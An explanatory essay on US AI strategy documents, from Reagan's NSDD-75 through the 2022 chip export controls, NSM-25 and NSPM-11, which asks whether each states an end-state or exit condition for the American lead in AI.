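# What official United States AI strategy documents say about how an American lead would be used or ended

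## What is an end-state, and which documents set American AI strategy?

The United States government has declared leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) a goal since at least February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". President Joe Biden kept the goal, as did Trump when he returned to office in January 2025. Both presidents have pursued it by promoting American research and data centres, bringing AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and restricting the technology that some foreign buyers can obtain. Both see China as the main rival. It is less clear what would follow if the United States succeeded. A government can want a lead in order to achieve something else, such as changing a rival's conduct, or it can simply want to stay ahead for as long as possible.

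A lead here means the gap between American AI capability and that of the nearest rival, however one measures it. Much of the policy concerns compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model.

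Chips and weights are therefore natural targets for export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department keeps the list and grants licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The effect of a control depends heavily on how officials judge applications. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for certain chips going to China but changed the chance of getting a licence, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

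### Aims that can be completed and aims that cannot

An end-state is the lasting condition that a strategy is meant to bring about, as distinct from the steps towards it. An open-ended aim seeks to maintain a condition, such as a lead, with no point at which the aim is complete. An exit condition is a stated event, date or threshold at which a policy would stop or change. A policy can have an end-state or an exit condition without the other. For example, a control that lapses after three years, whatever has happened, has an exit condition but no end-state. Two official documents from the last decade of the Cold War and its aftermath show the difference.

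President Ronald Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD-75) on 17 January 1983. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's history of the period. The directive, the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), gave American officials three tasks: to contain and over time reverse Soviet expansion, to promote change inside the Soviet Union "toward a more pluralistic political and economic system", and to negotiate agreements on terms of strict reciprocity. Political change inside the Soviet Union is an end-state, a lasting condition described in advance. It would have made the contest less necessary, because Reagan's officials traced Soviet aggressiveness to the country's internal system.

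National Security Decision Directive 75 gave the policy as a whole no exit condition. It forecast no quick results and five to ten years of uncertainty. It allowed economic concessions in return for better Soviet behaviour, but said they could not alter the basic direction of policy. It came closer to an exit condition on Afghanistan. The United States was to keep the burden on Moscow heavy while the occupation continued, which implies that a Soviet withdrawal would have removed the reason for doing so. The directive's last page denied planning an "open-ended, sterile confrontation" and described the policy as a search for a stable long-term basis for relations.

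Nine years later the Soviet Union was gone, and Pentagon officials were drafting a new Defense Planning Guidance, the internal document the armed services use to plan their forces and budgets. They circulated a draft, *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (1992), on 18 February. Its first objective was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" that posed a threat on the Soviet scale, on former Soviet territory or elsewhere. To achieve this, it called for keeping the means of "deterring potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role". *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a scholarly account of the episode, describes the draft as a blueprint for maintaining and extending unchallenged supremacy.

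This aim is open-ended. If no rival had appeared by 1999, the task for 2000 would have been the same. The document did express a hope for more democracies and open economies, and for an order that took enough account of the other industrial nations' interests that none of them would try to overturn it. But it gave officials no way to tell when the work of preventing rivals was finished.

A recipient of the draft leaked it to the *New York Times*, which ran it on the front page on 8 March 1992. *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of the declassified papers from the National Security Archive, a research institute, reports that White House and State Department officials called the draft "dumb". Senator Joseph Biden, who as president would sign the 2024 AI memorandum, criticised its "Pax Americana" thinking. Later drafts dropped the words about a new rival. The journalist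 James Mann, whom the Archive quotes, judged that the revised version kept most of the original ideas in gentler language, with "hostile power" in place of "rival". The AI documents of two administrations may likewise differ more in vocabulary than in aim, or the reverse.

### Four questions for a strategy built on a lead

A reader who wants to know where such a strategy is supposed to arrive can put four questions to its text:

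1. What counts as success?
2. What is the lead for?
3. What becomes of rivals?
4. When does the competition end?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A government might define success precisely, as having the best models or the most data centres, and never explain what it would do with them. It might also explain the purpose, such as deterring an attack, but leave open whether the need for deterrence will ever end.

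The question about rivals matters in practice because a rival's response depends partly on the future it expects. Reagan's officials wanted Moscow to understand that genuine restraint could lead to a relationship with important benefits for the Soviet Union. The 1992 draft instead offered to protect a potential competitor's legitimate interests within an order that the United States would continue to lead. A state content with second place might have accepted this, but one that wanted more could expect only deterrence.

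### Four kinds of document

American AI strategy is spread across executive orders, presidential memoranda, an action plan and agency rules, which differ widely in whom they bind and how hard they are to undo.

An executive order is a written document in which a president directs policy, usually by instructing executive branch officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power that comes from the Constitution or from Congress. Orders affect private citizens and companies mostly indirectly, through how officials apply the law. A later president can revoke an order by signing another, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated.

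A presidential memorandum works in much the same way, and Richards finds no clear difference of substance between the two. Each administration chooses its own name for those on national security. Biden issued National Security Memoranda (NSM), and Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPM). They bind the departments and agencies that receive them. The current one on AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ends with a standard clause that prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government in court.

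Directives of this kind remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, until a successor amends, repeals or replaces them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) notes. For example, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024 to carry out a section of his October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the memorandum stayed in force for another sixteen months, until one sentence of NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced it.

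A new memorandum can replace an earlier one without reversing its policy. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda.

An action plan is a public statement of policy with recommendations for government departments. It has no legal force of its own and takes effect only as officials turn it into orders, rules, contracts and budgets. A president can drop it without any formal step. The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, and Trump signed three executive orders the same day on subjects it covers: AI exports, permits for data centres and government purchases of AI.

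An interim final rule is a regulation, and it binds companies as well as officials. An agency ordinarily publishes a proposal and collects comments before settling the text, but it puts an interim final rule into force first and takes comments afterwards. The Commerce Department used this form for the diffusion rule, its scheme for licensing exports of AI chips and model weights worldwide. It published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. A notice on JD Supra, a legal news site, also gives 15 May as the deadline for comments.

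An agency has to make a new rule to undo an existing one. Congress can also disapprove a new rule within 60 days, using special procedures under the Congressional Review Act. Two days before the diffusion rule's compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule in a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. A year later, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed a rulemaking to rescind it. GAO also held that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. For about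 eighteen months, then, the United States had a worldwide licensing regime that was legally in effect but that its own officials treated as rescinded.

Commerce ended that on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, mainly about customers in China and other arms-embargoed countries who remotely use advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to Commerce.

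According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), Commerce removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. It kept a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of an older rule that covers certain chips made abroad. Some less exact accounts treat the repeal as complete, including Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

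### The documents and their status in December 2026

The White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists thirteen executive orders from February 2019 to June 2026. Several deal with narrower matters such as schooling or childhood cancer. The documents below bear most directly on the lead and its use. The "technology stack" in one title means all the layers of AI technology: chips, data centres, models, applications and standards.

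| Date | Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25, on AI and national security | Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11 replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| 15 January 2025 | Diffusion rule, on exports of chips and model weights | Interim final rule | Commerce stopped enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 |
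| 23 January 2025 | "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" | Executive order | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" | Action plan | Current policy, without legal force of its own |
| 23 July 2025 | "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" | Executive order | In force |
| 2 June 2026 | "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" | Executive order | In force |
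| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11, on AI in the national security agencies | Presidential memorandum | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access to advanced chips | Interim final rule | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyber operations, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

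Executive orders generally carry no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so the lack of one in an AI order is no evidence that the policy is meant to be permanent. The lack of a described outcome is harder to explain by the type of document. NSDD-75 was also an instruction from President Reagan to his own departments, with details on gas pipelines and cultural exchanges, yet its nine pages also described the kind of Soviet Union his staff hoped to see.

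### What the public texts cannot settle

Part of the record is secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. So even if the public texts contain no end-state, the government may still have one.

The two Cold War examples suggest taking this limit seriously. NSDD-75 was secret when Reagan approved it, and officials were to share it only with those who needed to know. The public learned of the 1992 draft through a leak. When the Pentagon eventually declassified that draft, it blacked out passages that the *New York Times* had printed in 1992, as the National Security Archive found by comparing the two versions.

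Still, a secret annex could fill only some of the gap. An allied government deciding whether to build on American chips has to rely on what Washington makes public, and Beijing has only that and what its spies learn. An end-state meant to influence either government does little good if it is secret. NSDD-75, a Reagan administration directive from 1983, recognized this problem. Although its text was secret, it said that Washington had to make clear to the Soviets what restraint would bring, and that the American people had to understand and support the policy.

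## Where did the aim of the largest possible lead come from?

In March 2021 an official commission advised the United States to keep a lead of two generations in chips. Eighteen months later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called instead for the largest lead the country could get. Three weeks after that, the Commerce Department issued export rules that had the same effect.

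### Two generations ahead

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and said the United States should remain "at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced chips.

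A generation is one step in manufacturing technology that lets a chipmaker fit more circuitry into the same space. New generations have come roughly every two years, so the commissioners were asking for a lead of about four years. A Reuters story in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, describes the recommendation as formalising regulators' longstanding practice of holding China's chip industry two generations back. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, said the United States already had such a lead, according to the consulting firm WestExec. He worried about Taiwan, the source of much of the world's hardware, and said that if China absorbed the island, the United States might find itself two generations behind.

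The commissioners expected the United States to keep its lead mainly by innovating faster. *Technology Protection*, NSCAI's chapter on export controls and research security, calls out-innovating competitors the dominant part of any strategy and gives controls a supporting role. Under NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would normally refuse to sell China the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. But the commissioners warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage American chipmakers and leave the country less competitive overall. They proposed that sellers of high-end AI chips certify that buyers would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance, and report any they sold to China. They also wrote, in a passage Klein quoted in the *South China Morning Post*, that the two countries could compete without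 "severing all technology commerce".

"At least" makes two generations a minimum, and nothing in the recommendation would have stopped the United States from going further. Officials could still check whether they were succeeding by comparing the best American and Chinese chips in any year. But by the definitions used here the aim was open-ended, because the United States would have to keep up the lead indefinitely. The commissioners wrote of winning the technology competition, but they also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", meaning that AI is much broader than any single breakthrough. The two races also differ because a race to the Moon ends when somebody lands.

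### Sullivan drops the sliding scale

Sullivan announced the change on 16 September 2022 at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, so the level that rivals could reach rose as American technology advanced. "That is not the strategic environment we are in today," he said. He said the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, such as advanced logic chips (which do the calculating) and memory chips.

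He argued partly that a few fields would matter far more than the rest over the coming decade, and that computing was one of them because advances there feed into almost every science and into military modernisation. He also argued that the rival was determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. He pointed to Russia as evidence that export controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces, as well as prevent sales. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies had restricted technology exports so heavily that, by his account, Russia was putting dishwasher chips into military equipment.

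In a *Foreign Affairs* essay written after he left office, Sullivan said the older approach had been comfortable because American policymakers assumed their lead would last, perhaps without much effort. For decades, he wrote, they had thought of China as a copycat running the same race a few steps behind.

If that assumption was wrong, there was a good case for a wider margin than four years. A rich and determined rival may catch up faster than planners expect, and misjudging its progress does less harm when the gap is large. This supports a lead of more than two generations, but it does not show that every further increase is worth having, and Sullivan did not say how large a lead would be enough. "As possible" does imply some practical limits, such as how far allies will cooperate and how many sales American chipmakers can afford to lose, but these do not establish how large a lead the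 United States needs. The Russian example supports a different aim, damaging an adversary, which a government could pursue regardless of how far ahead its own chips were.

### A fixed threshold in the export rules

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. Senior officials hailed this as a paradigm shift, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*. The government had controlled some chip technology before, but it had approved most export licence applications, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

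The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds, and officials would refuse the licence by default. The first threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The second was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.

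Both numbers were absolute, and neither the Bureau's explanation of the rule nor the entry for these chips contains a schedule for raising them as technology improves or a date for reviewing them. The Bureau promised to replace its own controls if one of the international export control groups adopted controls on the same technology, but that would only change who imposed the restriction. It also asked for comments on whether a "broader or different" control was warranted. The rule did set an expiry date for an exemption, which let companies that used Chinese suppliers to assemble or test these chips for customers elsewhere continue without individual licences until 7 April 2023.

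### An illustration: a sliding limit and a frozen one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best American chip doubles in performance every two years, that each doubling counts as one generation, and that the rival can get chips only by buying them from the United States. A sliding limit lets the rival buy chips that are two generations old. A frozen limit permanently caps its purchases at the performance of the best chip in year 0.

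| Year | Best American chip | Best chip allowed by sliding limit | Gap | Best chip allowed by frozen limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 times | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 times | 1 | 4 times |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 times | 1 | 8 times |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 times | 1 | 16 times |
| 10 | 32 | 8 | 4 times | 1 | 32 times |

The sliding limit keeps the gap permanently at two doublings, or fourfold. Under the frozen limit, the gap after *t* years is 2 to the power *t*/2, so it doubles every two years even though nobody tightens the rule. The frozen limit is less restrictive for the first four years, but after six years the gap is eightfold.

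Real chips improve less regularly. The *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023), from Schmidt's think tank SCSP, warned that Moore's Law, the prediction that available computing power would double every two years, was breaking down. If computing power doubled every three years, the frozen limit would produce a fourfold gap after six years instead of an eightfold one. The gap would still grow for as long as American chips improved.

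The assumption that the rival makes no good chips of its own matters more. If its factories can make better chips than the frozen limit allows, the limit no longer determines the gap. This helps explain why the October rule also covered chipmaking equipment. The Bureau wrote that China's ability to produce such chips at home would itself be contrary to American interests.

If the aim is a limited lead, officials can reach the target, say so, and turn to maintaining it. They can also tell the rival to expect to remain about four years behind while its own computers keep improving. The aim of the largest possible lead has no such end point, because under that aim an eightfold gap is better than a fourfold one, and a sixteenfold gap is better still. The rival can then expect no improvement except what it achieves by itself or through a change in American policy, which gives it a strong reason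 to build its own industry.

The rule did not commit the United States to an ever-growing gap, because officials can always change a fixed limit, and later administrations did change the terms on which China could buy chips. But a sliding limit loosens automatically, whereas with a fixed one officials must decide to let the rival have more and defend that decision.

### What the competition with China was for

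Five days after the chip rule, Biden published a general strategy that made the lead part of competition with China. The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) gave priority to "maintaining an enduring competitive edge" over China, which it described as the only country with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it. Han noted in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, that the word "competition" appears in various forms more than 100 times in the strategy.

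Biden's staff were competing to shape the world order. They wanted a world that was "free, open, secure, and prosperous", in which states would respect one another's borders and political independence, countries would choose their own foreign policies, information would flow freely, and governments would uphold human rights. This comes close to an end-state for the world as a whole. Their aim for China was more modest, since they said that the two countries could coexist peacefully and that the United States sought neither conflict nor a new Cold War. They also said Americans could be secure without governments everywhere being "remade in America's image". Reagan's 1983 directive, by contrast, had sought political change inside the Soviet Union. Sullivan had argued for coexistence with China in a 2019 article with Kurt Campbell.

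The edge was therefore a means of protecting the order the United States wanted, so an American government could in principle decide that it was far enough ahead. The strategy's section on China gives no measure for deciding this. It calls the next ten years "the decisive decade" because choices made in those years were to determine America's competitive position "long into the future", which implies that the competition would continue after the decade ended.

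### "Small yard, high fence"

Beijing called the controls a technology blockade. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, a speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan (2023) answered that they were narrow and would stay focused on "technology that could tilt the military balance". He said the United States was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence", meaning that it controlled a limited set of goods but made those goods hard to get out. He noted that trade between the United States and China had set a record the year before, and he endorsed Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's view that the two countries could have a healthy economic competition. In October 2024, Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reported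 him as saying that the yard was small and that the administration did not want to expand it "needlessly". He also said that a return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade would be a mistake.

The reply holds up well on the range of goods, since most of what the two countries trade was never inside the yard of controlled technologies. But a government can control very few technologies and still want the largest possible lead in each of them.

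A better defence of the frozen threshold rests on the military purposes the Bureau gave for its rule, which included designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. A given simulation of a nuclear explosion needs the same computing power in 2032 as it did in 2022. If the aim is to keep that power out of a weapons laboratory, a fixed threshold makes sense, and the growing gap can be an unintended side effect. This defence is weaker for other uses on the Bureau's list, such as electronic warfare and faster military decisions, where the advantage depends on being better than the opponent. It is also hard to reconcile with Sullivan's speech three weeks earlier, in which the lead itself was the goal.

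The controls covered a wider range of customers than of goods. Officials would presume that a licence to export a controlled chip to China should be denied, whether the buyer was an army laboratory or a hospital. The Bureau justified this by saying that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, which makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons programmes. That may well be right, but the controls also kept these chips from civilian firms. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in chips because so much else depends on them. For the same reason, a control on chips alone can hold back much of an economy, even if the officials who designed it don't intend that.

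Outside observers disagreed about how narrow the policy was. The Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm (ISDP 2023) judged that the administration had moved from outpacing China to "broadly suppressing" its advances. Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, argued in a Brookings collection of responses to the 2023 speech that the "small yard" was too small and that the two economies should separate.

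Near the end of that speech, Sullivan asked what success would look like. He described an international economic system that would serve American workers and industry, the climate, national security and the world's poorest countries. It would include new norms for technology that affects national security, and those norms would not obstruct wider trade. He did not say what success would look like for the chip controls.

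By then, people in both parties thought a lead of a generation or two was too small. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), under a Republican majority, argued that trying to stay that far ahead through innovation alone would fail against China, and that the United States also had to deny and delay China's access to critical technologies. People in Schmidt's own circle had also changed their position. Under the heading "Desired Endstate", the 2023 plan for computing (SCSP, 2023) describes a future that the United States "dominates", rather than the two-generation lead that Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021.

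## What did the 2024 national security memorandum want a lead for?

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. Sullivan presented it that morning at the National Defense University as the country's first strategy for using AI, and managing its risks, in national security. The 2022 chip rule had shown how the administration meant to hold China back. NSM-25 explains what the administration thought a lead in AI was good for, including what other countries would gain from it.

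### Two measures of success

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) sets three objectives for federal agencies. The first is to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which includes remaining the most attractive country for AI talent and the home of the most sophisticated computing facilities (section 2(a)). The second is to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards (section 2(b)). The third is to keep building a "stable and responsible framework" for international AI governance with allies and partners (section 2(c)).

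Section 2(c) also contains the memorandum's only definition of success. Under that definition, American success in the age of AI depends on "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation". It also depends on leadership in developing "effective global norms" and in working through institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. The United States could therefore have the best models in the world and still fail, for example if no other government accepted its rules for using them.

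Both halves of the definition, though, describe where the United States stands relative to everyone else, first in preeminence and then in leadership on norms. Only the word "effective" concerns results in the rest of the world, and the memorandum does not say what a norm must achieve to count as effective.

The two measures can also conflict, and the memorandum gives no rule for choosing between them. Geoffrey Gertz commented on this passage in *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of notes on the text from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He welcomed the commitment to international governance. But he warned that American controls on chip imports had made several countries fear that Washington would decide alone who gets advanced AI, and that this was driving them to build "sovereign AI" of their own. Controls that protect American preeminence can therefore lose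 the United States the trust it needs to lead on norms.

### What others would gain from an American lead

In section 1(f), Biden warned that giving up the technological edge would harm American security and "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide". Section 3(a) lists the benefits of leadership. According to that section, leading in responsible AI development helps at home by making new security applications possible, growing the economy and guarding against strategic surprise, meaning a rival's breakthrough that catches the country unprepared. Abroad, American technological leadership lets "like-minded entities" act together to limit misuse and accidents, give priority to vital research and prevent the "unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism", which is governments' use of digital technology to watch and control their people. These "entities" could include companies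 and laboratories as well as states.

The memorandum does not explain step by step how a lead would do all this, but other parts suggest how it could help with misuse and accidents. Section 3.3 made the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for developers willing to have their frontier models tested before release. The Institute was to check whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, among other dangers. A government can most easily arrange such tests with companies in its own country, and in 2024 the leading developers were American.

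Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the early results in *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the Institute access to their systems before release, and ten countries with similar bodies had met in San Francisco to work on common technical standards. With a lead, this group could study a dangerous capability before less careful developers had it.

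The United States would use its lead to counter digital authoritarianism through trade. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said that Chinese digital infrastructure could enable mass surveillance and censorship, so the United States had to offer other countries "a more attractive path" before they went too far along the Chinese one. Sam Howell of CNAS went further, arguing that the first country to develop and deploy powerful new tools will have the advantage in determining whether they protect or undermine democratic values.

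These are reasonable arguments for having some lead, but they call for different kinds of lead, and none supports one that grows without limit. To test a model before rivals have its equal, a country needs a head start long enough to run the tests and fix any problems they find, which might take only months. Winning customers abroad depends on price as well as quality, and Howell's colleague Ruby Scanlon noted that China can undercut competitors with artificially cheap systems. A country can avoid strategic surprise if it has good intelligence on its rivals and can keep up with them. Economic growth does not require a rival to be behind at all.

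The benefits to others also depend on whether the United States keeps testing its models, follows its own rules and shares what it learns while it is ahead. A later president could drop those practices and still keep the lead.

### A lead of no stated size

The drafters described the lead in several ways:

| Section | What the United States is to do |
|---|---|
| 2(a) | "lead the world's development" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
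| 3(a) | "preserve and expand" its advantages in AI |
| 3.1(d) | "retain its lead in AI" by developing the most sophisticated chips and building the most advanced computing facilities |
| 3.2(a) | "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities" by protecting American technology from foreign intelligence services |
| 4(a) | achieve "global leadership in national security applications of AI" |

None of these phrases includes a size or a date for the lead, so the aim is open-ended. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, saw in the memorandum a desire to "cement" the current American advantage. At the launch, Sullivan described "a lead that we want to extend". The memorandum does not, however, repeat his 2022 call for the largest possible lead.

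The memorandum's public text also leaves out export controls. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of* (2024), held the day before the release, a senior official said that the memorandum endorsed such protection at a high level. Its specific tasks are defensive, such as gathering more intelligence on foreign spying against the AI industry, finding weak points in the supply chain and screening foreign investment. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) counted more than 80 compulsory tasks and thought they were partly meant to slow the country's adversaries. That describes the administration's wider policy well, but in the public text the United States keeps its lead mostly by working faster and guarding its secrets.

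In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston argued that NSM-25 finally gave allies the larger reason for the 2022 chip controls, which was that Washington considered frontier AI critical to its security. Some allies had found the rule's military justification incomplete. The larger reason explained why the United States wanted a lead, but not how much of a lead would be enough.

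The memorandum comes closest to measuring the American lead in section 3.1(c)(iii), where Biden ordered an economic assessment of the American AI industry's competitive advantage within 180 days. This was a single study, and the memorandum set no target to compare the result against. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS welcomed it, but said that the United States had no standing capability for comparing its technology with that of other countries, and often discovered too late that it was behind. Without that capability, the government would also struggle to tell whether it was far enough ahead.

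It is also not obvious whether the lead that counts is between laboratories or between militaries. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, considered the possibility that the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors while the Pentagon was five to ten years behind American companies in adopting AI. Even on the most favourable of these figures, a two-year lead and a five-year delay, the American military's AI would be three years behind the best Chinese models. If the Chinese military adopted its own country's models in less than three years, it would have the newer technology, and Scharre wrote that the American lead then "doesn't amount to much".

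Sullivan had the same worry, and compared it to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. The memorandum's section 4 therefore deals largely with hiring, procurement and approval procedures. If the benefit depends on use, a larger lead in models will help little until the agencies catch up with the companies.

The memorandum's longest timetable is for reporting. Section 6(b) required the heads of seven departments and agencies to report to the president by July 2025 and then every year "for at least the next 5 years". They had to describe what they had done and what they planned to do next, but were not required to report how far ahead the country was.

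### Rivals as threats

NSM-25 does not name China, although Allen and Goldston of CSIS read most of the text as being about how to outcompete it. Section 3.1(a) describes competitors as working hard to catch up, section 3.2(a) as trying to obtain the fruits of American research, and section 4.2(c) as potential saboteurs of AI systems. The public text never describes the relationship the United States wanted with a competitor that had fallen far behind, caught up or accepted American norms.

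Officials told Allen and Goldston that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum. The two analysts cite the example of NSC-68, a 1950 report that recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms against the Soviet Union. They call the comparison imperfect because NSM-25 does not call for an arms build-up. Unlike NSM-25, NSC-68 also stated a hope for what would become of the rival, "a fundamental change in the nature of the Soviet system".

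At the CSIS event in December 2024, Allen asked Buchanan what the administration had been trying to accomplish with the memorandum, and what would have to happen under Trump for it to succeed. Buchanan replied that private companies, not the Pentagon, were paying for this technology, and that the government had to work out how to bring it in. He did not describe a result that would count as success. Earlier he had summed up the purpose as accelerating the technology, retaining American leadership and using it to protect the country.

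Later in the conversation, Buchanan listed the administration's priorities in AI and included "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own". This goes further than the public text, since a country can lead a rival that also has the technology. Buchanan was speaking live and may have worded the remark loosely, but nothing in NSM-25 rules out the goal as he stated it.

Sullivan was more conciliatory. He said the United States should always be willing to talk with China about AI, to understand the risks better and counter misperceptions, and he mentioned a first meeting of experts in Geneva that May. But he closed by promising that "we will win the competition for the 21st century".

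### Could norms be the end-state?

If NSM-25 contains an end-state, it is in the plans for international norms. In section 5(a), Biden cited two kinds of precedent for AI, the nonproliferation regimes for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and the "multi-stakeholder governance of the Internet", in which governments share decisions with companies, engineers and civil society. He concluded that AI would likewise require new global norms and coordination mechanisms, and that the United States had to help craft them.

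These precedents went well beyond rules for competing, because in each one the United States accepted limits on itself or handed over control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons, while the United States and the other recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban those weapons for every member, including the United States. The United States negotiated the nuclear and biological treaties with the Soviet Union, its main rival. In 2016 the Commerce Department gave up its formal oversight of the internet's domain name system. A similar settlement for AI would be an end-state, with shared rules that also bound the leading country and outlasted its lead.

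Some details support this reading. Section 2(c) includes norms in its definition of success, and section 5(b) adds "equitable access to AI's benefits" as a goal. The norms were also meant for countries that were not allies, since they were to match, among other texts, a United Nations resolution on AI. The White House noted in its summary of the memorandum that the resolution passed unanimously with China as a co-sponsor.

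On balance, though, the norms look more like rules for how to compete, which leave open when the competition ends. The definition of success in section 2(c) requires preeminence as well as norms, so the United States would still have failed if China drew level and both countries kept every rule. The memorandum also does not provide for the United States to slow down, share its technology or accept equality once other countries have adopted the norms.

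The agreements Biden wanted to build on do not limit how powerful a model can be, so every country could follow them and still race as hard as before. The G7 code of conduct for AI developers draws heavily on voluntary commitments by American companies. The Political Declaration on military AI, which 56 countries had signed, sets out principles for responsible use.

Biden's officials also defended safeguards as a way to move faster. Sullivan said that uncertainty breeds caution, and recalled that safety standards had allowed early trains to run at higher speeds. Buchanan made the same comparison in December. On the background call, an official said that agencies experiment less with AI when they do not know what the rules allow, so clear prohibitions would speed up adoption. This is sensible advice for a large bureaucracy, and it does not mean that the officials were insincere about human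 rights. But it treats norms as a means to the lead, not as the end-state the lead would serve.

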